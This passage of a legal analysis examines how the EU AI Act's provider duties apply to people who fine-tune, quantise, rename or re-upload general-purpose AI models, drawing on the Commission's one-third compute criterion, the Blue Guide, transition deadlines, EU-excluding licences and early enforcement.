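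It is also unclear how much the extra test would achieve for ordinary models, since their providers have no duty under Articles 53 and 54 to assess or reduce risks. Someone who cheaply fine-tuned such a model on hate speech and published it under an open licence would, as a provider, have to have a copyright policy and summarise the fine-tuning data. The test would matter much more for models with systemic risk, although Hacker and Holweg would apply Article 55 only if the modification changed a systemic risk.

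### Regulating modifiers or original developers

Williams and colleagues consider more generally whether governments should regulate people who modify models. The main argument in favour is that modifiers can undo what the original developer did to comply with the law, and a regulator with no power over them cannot intervene directly. With clear duties, well-meaning modifiers would also know what to do. Even light duties, such as registration, would let regulators see who is changing models and how.

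However, there are many modifiers, from private individuals to multinational companies, and regulators would struggle to supervise them all. Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small developers, some of whom would give up or ignore the rules. Many modifiers also know too little about the original model to recognise a new risk. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, because someone who has the weights can test the modified model more thoroughly than someone who fine-tunes through a company's online interface.

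Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate modifiers only if their changes are likely to create an unacceptable risk and the resulting duties would meaningfully reduce it. They want any criterion for selecting modifiers to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. The one-third criterion is a poor proxy for risk, but it is easy to measure and not too broad. It is harder to game if the Commission treats a split training run as one modification.

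The Commission defends its approach mostly as a way to limit the burden on companies. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It is looking for other criteria that smaller developers could easily use, and says it may later consider benchmarks when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

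Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could already treat a modification that uses little compute but is dangerous as significant. This answers part of the objection, but it also makes it less certain who counts as a provider. The criterion can still offer certainty if the Commission makes exceptions rarely and for obvious cases, such as a modification that gives a model with systemic risk a dangerous new capability. A hobbyist who quantises a 7-billion-parameter model would then be unlikely to count as a provider.

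The other reply is that the original provider should deal with foreseeable modifications. Williams and colleagues expect that some such duties will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. An original developer could test before release how modifications might make its model more dangerous, or leave a safety margin for likely improvements. For models with systemic risk, the Commission excuses original providers from foreseeing the effects of modifications above the one-third threshold, which suggests it expects them to consider smaller ones.

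For open-weight models, most of this work has to happen before release. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own interface can monitor customers and withdraw access, but Alibaba cannot recall Qwen2.5-7B from everyone who has downloaded it. If the original model has no systemic risk, its provider has no duty under Article 55 to consider what modifiers might do with it.

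## Is each re-upload a new placing on the EU market?

Someone who re-uploads an unchanged copy of a model is almost certainly not its provider, but someone who publishes a derivative above the one-third criterion is usually the provider of that derivative. Most fine-tunes, merges and quantised versions on Hugging Face fall between these cases, so it is unclear whose model has been placed on the market.

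To be a provider, someone must both develop a model and place it on the market. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free. An upload therefore counts as placing on the market only if it is the first supply of the model on the EU market and is part of a commercial activity.

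### First supply

In the July 2025 text of its guidelines, the European Commission gives the first upload of a model to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it as one example of placing on the market. This could mean the first time anyone uploads the model, or its first upload to a particular repository. The former fits Article 3(9) better, because a model can have only one first supply in the EU. Once Alibaba has put Qwen2.5-7B on Hugging Face, a person who copies it to another repository is only making it available again.

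The Commission wants its examples read together with the Blue Guide, which applies "placing on the market" to each individual product, not to a product type. When a new safety rule takes effect, for example, every individual kettle a company supplies for the first time after that date must comply, even if the company has sold the same kind for years. Applied literally to AI models, this would make every uploaded copy, and perhaps every download, a separate product with its own first supply.

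The literal reading can't be right for models, because Article 3(9) refers to the model, which is more like the design of the kettle than a single kettle. That reading would also conflict with the Commission's idea of a single model lifecycle and take away the extra time that providers of older models have to comply. Alibaba, for example, would have lost that time as soon as somebody downloaded a copy after 2 August 2025.

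### Supply in the EU

Hugging Face is open to users almost everywhere, so an uploader may reach the EU market without intending to. Under EU market surveillance law, physical goods sold online count as being on the EU market only if the offer targets customers in the EU. Being able to open the website from Europe is not enough. If the Toronto developer trained her model only on Ontario tenancy law, she could argue that she targeted nobody in Europe.

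This probably would not help her. The Commission's repository example contains no targeting condition, and it is unclear whether the rules for online sales of goods extend to AI models. Anyone who uploads a model to a public repository without restrictions should probably assume it has reached the EU market.

### Hobbyists and commercial activity

Private individuals have a stronger argument that their re-uploads are not commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, an activity is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case, looking at how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should in principle not count as commercial.

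The Blue Guide's approach to occasional supply suits someone who knits toys for a church fair better than someone who publishes model weights. A hobbyist may upload a single file that a hundred thousand people download within a month. Her supply is occasional, but it has the reach of a commercial product, and the Blue Guide's factors don't directly address reach.

If the tenancy model is her only upload and she has no related business, the Toronto developer has a good argument that she would not be placing a model on the market even if she had exceeded the one-third criterion. The argument fails if she runs a legal-advice company and gives the model away to attract clients. A volunteer who quantises hundreds of new releases a year and accepts donations is in between, since the uploads are regular even if they earn little.

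Giving a model away does not by itself make the activity non-commercial. The words "free of charge" in the definition support this reading, and so does the open-source exemption. The exemption is only for providers who don't monetise their models, and they must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary. If every unmonetised release were non-commercial, nobody using the exemption would be a provider, and those two duties would apply to no one. The legislators must have thought that some free releases are commercial. Alibaba's are an obvious example, because open models can bring customers to its cloud business.

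The Commission doesn't explain in the guidelines where hobbyists stand. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) finds the clarifications on placing on the market useful but not sufficient on their own. A hobbyist who stays far below the one-third compute criterion is safer relying on that test than arguing that her activity is not commercial.

### An unchanged copy

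Suppose someone downloads Qwen2.5-7B and uploads the same files to his own account as a backup. Alibaba has already placed the model on the market, and he has developed nothing, so he is not a provider on either ground. In the Blue Guide's terms, he resembles a distributor, who passes on a product that the manufacturer or importer has already placed on the market. The Act imposes duties on distributors and importers, but it defines both roles only for AI systems, so those duties don't apply to someone who copies a model.

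The answer is probably the same if he renames the copy. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk AI system becomes its provider, but the Act has no such rule for models. Article 3(3) also requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed. The renamed copy may still breach the original licence, for example if he removes the copyright notices.

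A company does not become a model's provider by hosting the repository it is uploaded to. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer uploads its own model to a repository that another company hosts, and the developer is the provider.

### A derivative above the one-third criterion

A modifier who exceeds the criterion generally becomes the provider of the modified model, and her first upload of it places it on the market, even if the original was released earlier. Clifford Chance points out that the Commission avoids calling the result a "new model", but the rules would make little sense if the modified model had no placing of its own. Anyone who later re-uploads her derivative unchanged is in the same position as the person who copied Qwen.

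The hobbyist defence would rarely matter here, because few hobbyists can afford that much computation. A group of volunteers who pool donated computing time might try it, and if it failed, they would have to work out who the provider was. When a collaborative project has a model developed and places it on the market, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though the collaborative itself might be the provider instead.

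### A derivative below the criterion

The Toronto developer used far less than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it, so under the Commission's test she is presumably not the modified model's provider. But the weights she uploaded differ from the ones Alibaba published, so the situation can be read in two ways.

On the first reading, the derivative is still Alibaba's model. The Blue Guide's standard of important changes supports this. Alibaba therefore remains the provider, and its placing on the market covers the derivative too. An advantage of this reading is that someone is responsible for at least the original training.

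However, the first reading doesn't make Alibaba responsible for the tenancy data. Alibaba has to update its documentation for its own later changes, but it has no duty to document changes made by a stranger in Toronto, and usually no way to find out about them. Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that such a modification complies. The firm argues that failing to update the documentation could frustrate the Act's transparency objectives.

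On the second reading, the fine-tune is a new model, as recital 97 suggests, but it has no provider. Alibaba didn't develop it in this form, and the Commission doesn't count the person who did as a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an ambiguity over whether some modified models are unregulated. It cites a July 2025 analysis of the guidelines by Koen Holtman and Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab. Chin also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two sources are not independent.

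Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the guidelines' lack of a clear definition of "AI model". They propose defining it as the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. An adapter would then be part of the model, while a system prompt or a database the model uses would not. This definition helps decide whether somebody has changed the model or only the system around it. It doesn't settle whether the Toronto developer made a new model, because her training clearly changed the parameters and they don't claim to resolve when a change is large enough to create a new model.

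The two readings make little difference to her, because she has no provider duties under either. They matter more to a company that wants to build her model into a product. Article 53(1)(b) entitles the company to documentation from the model's provider, and Article 89(2) lets it complain to the AI Office if the provider breaks the rules. On the first reading, the company can ask Alibaba for information about the original, subject to the open-source exemption, but on the second it has no one to ask. The second reading would be even worse for a model with systemic risk, because nobody would have to assess the derivative's risks.

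The first reading is therefore the better one for small changes, but the Blue Guide treats a modified product as new, however small the change, if somebody other than the original manufacturer sells it under their own name. Nearly every derivative on Hugging Face appears under the uploader's account name, and the Toronto developer renamed hers as well. If the Commission applied this passage to models, almost every fine-tuner would be a provider, the outcome it designed the one-third criterion to avoid. The Commission's guidelines quote only the Blue Guide's sentence about important changes.

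Uploaders can name the base model and datasets on a Hugging Face model page, and adding a paragraph about the fine-tuning data would give downstream companies most of the information they lack. This is good practice, but the Act does not currently require it.

### Models from before August 2025

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B in September 2024, so it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Toronto developer may have published her derivative in 2026. Even before the guidelines appeared, people disagreed about whether the 2027 deadline also applies to derivatives like hers.

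Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (1 July 2025) argued that modifiers should have no duties while the original provider has none, however large the change. The law firm thought it would be "farcical" if a minor tweak brought duties when the whole original model brought none. It added that a modifier can't meaningfully explain a change to a model's architecture if no regulatory documentation describes the original architecture, and that small companies would bear much of the burden. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026, but the firm saw an immediate risk of private lawsuits against modifiers, while the original provider would still be protected.

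The European Commission published its guidelines seventeen days later and neither accepted nor rejected this proposal. It confirmed that the transition period covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, but the lifecycle includes only changes made by the original provider or on its behalf. Alibaba can therefore argue that it keeps the extra time if it fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B again. Clifford Chance sees an exception if the original provider does a new large pre-training run, since this would produce a new model.

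Under the one-third criterion, a minor tweak no longer makes anyone a provider, which answers the strongest part of Simmons & Simmons' argument. If a small derivative remains Alibaba's model, Alibaba's deadline applies to it too. That leaves the few outsiders who exceed the criterion. The wording of Article 111(3) is against them, since it gives the extra time to providers of models already on the market before August 2025, and their modified models were not. They also don't need the missing documentation, because their duties cover only the modification.

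Alibaba could make a large change to its old model and wait until August 2027 to comply, while an outsider who made the same change would have to comply immediately, which is still somewhat unfair. The guidelines don't address this, and they wouldn't bind a court in a private lawsuit either. The unequal treatment ends on 2 August 2027, but some information about older models may still be missing after that. The Commission accepts that their providers may be unable to recover some details of the training data, or may need disproportionate effort to do so. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps.

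### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers try to avoid falling under the Act by keeping their models out of Europe. The Chinese company Tencent released its language model Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025 under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea and forbids using, modifying or distributing the model there.

The European Commission addresses a related case, in which a company obtains a model outside the EU and builds it into a product for the EU market. The model then counts as placed on the market together with the product. The original developer is the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside other companies' systems, in which case the company that built the product becomes the model's provider. Tencent's licence seems clear enough to have this effect. A company in Lyon that built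 a chatbot on Hunyuan-A13B would then be responsible for a model whose training data it had never seen, and would also be in breach of the licence.

The Commission's rule doesn't cover someone who only re-uploads the model, because re-uploading involves no product. Suppose a student copies Hunyuan-A13B to her own Hugging Face page and removes the licence. If Tencent's exclusion means it never placed the model on the EU market, her copy may be the first supply there. The rule's stated purpose is to ensure that all GPAI models used in the EU comply with the Act, so one could extend it to make her the provider.

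The objection is again that the student developed nothing. The company in Lyon didn't develop the model either, so the Commission already stretches Article 3(3) in its rule for products. But that company chose to build a business on the model. Requiring a summary of Tencent's training data from a student who copied some files would stretch the article further. If a company later builds a product for the EU market on her copy, the existing rule would make that company the provider anyway.

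Her case is easier if she leaves the licence in place, because its terms forbid use in the EU and she is then hardly offering the model to the EU market. Tencent could still object that she has no permission to distribute the model there. That objection would fall under copyright and contract law, and the Act wouldn't protect her from it.

### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It made its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Such a request does not mean the Commission has found an infringement.

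No enforcement action against a re-uploader or a repository seems to have become public. This is unsurprising, since the Commission's test makes very few of them providers and the AI Office has limited staff. LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* predicted that the office would concentrate on the largest model providers and examine the rest of the chain only if something went wrong. The article adds that the office might check samples of fine-tuned models.

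Re-uploads could become a problem for the Commission if it ever orders a recall. It can order the provider to recall the model, and the provider can delete it from its own page. But people who upload unchanged copies are not providers, so the Commission can't use the same power against them. It would have to ask the repositories to remove the copies or rely on other laws, and it could do nothing about copies on private computers.

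Hugging Face's guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* comes with an interactive application that helps developers assess whether a project makes them a GPAI model provider and, if so, which articles apply. The guide draws on the Commission's guidelines, its code of practice and its template for training-data summaries. It is a sensible place to start for someone who has trained a model from scratch, or who has used far more or far less than a third of the original compute. A company that needs to know who is responsible for a small fine-tune it found on the site will have to ask the uploader or the AI Office.
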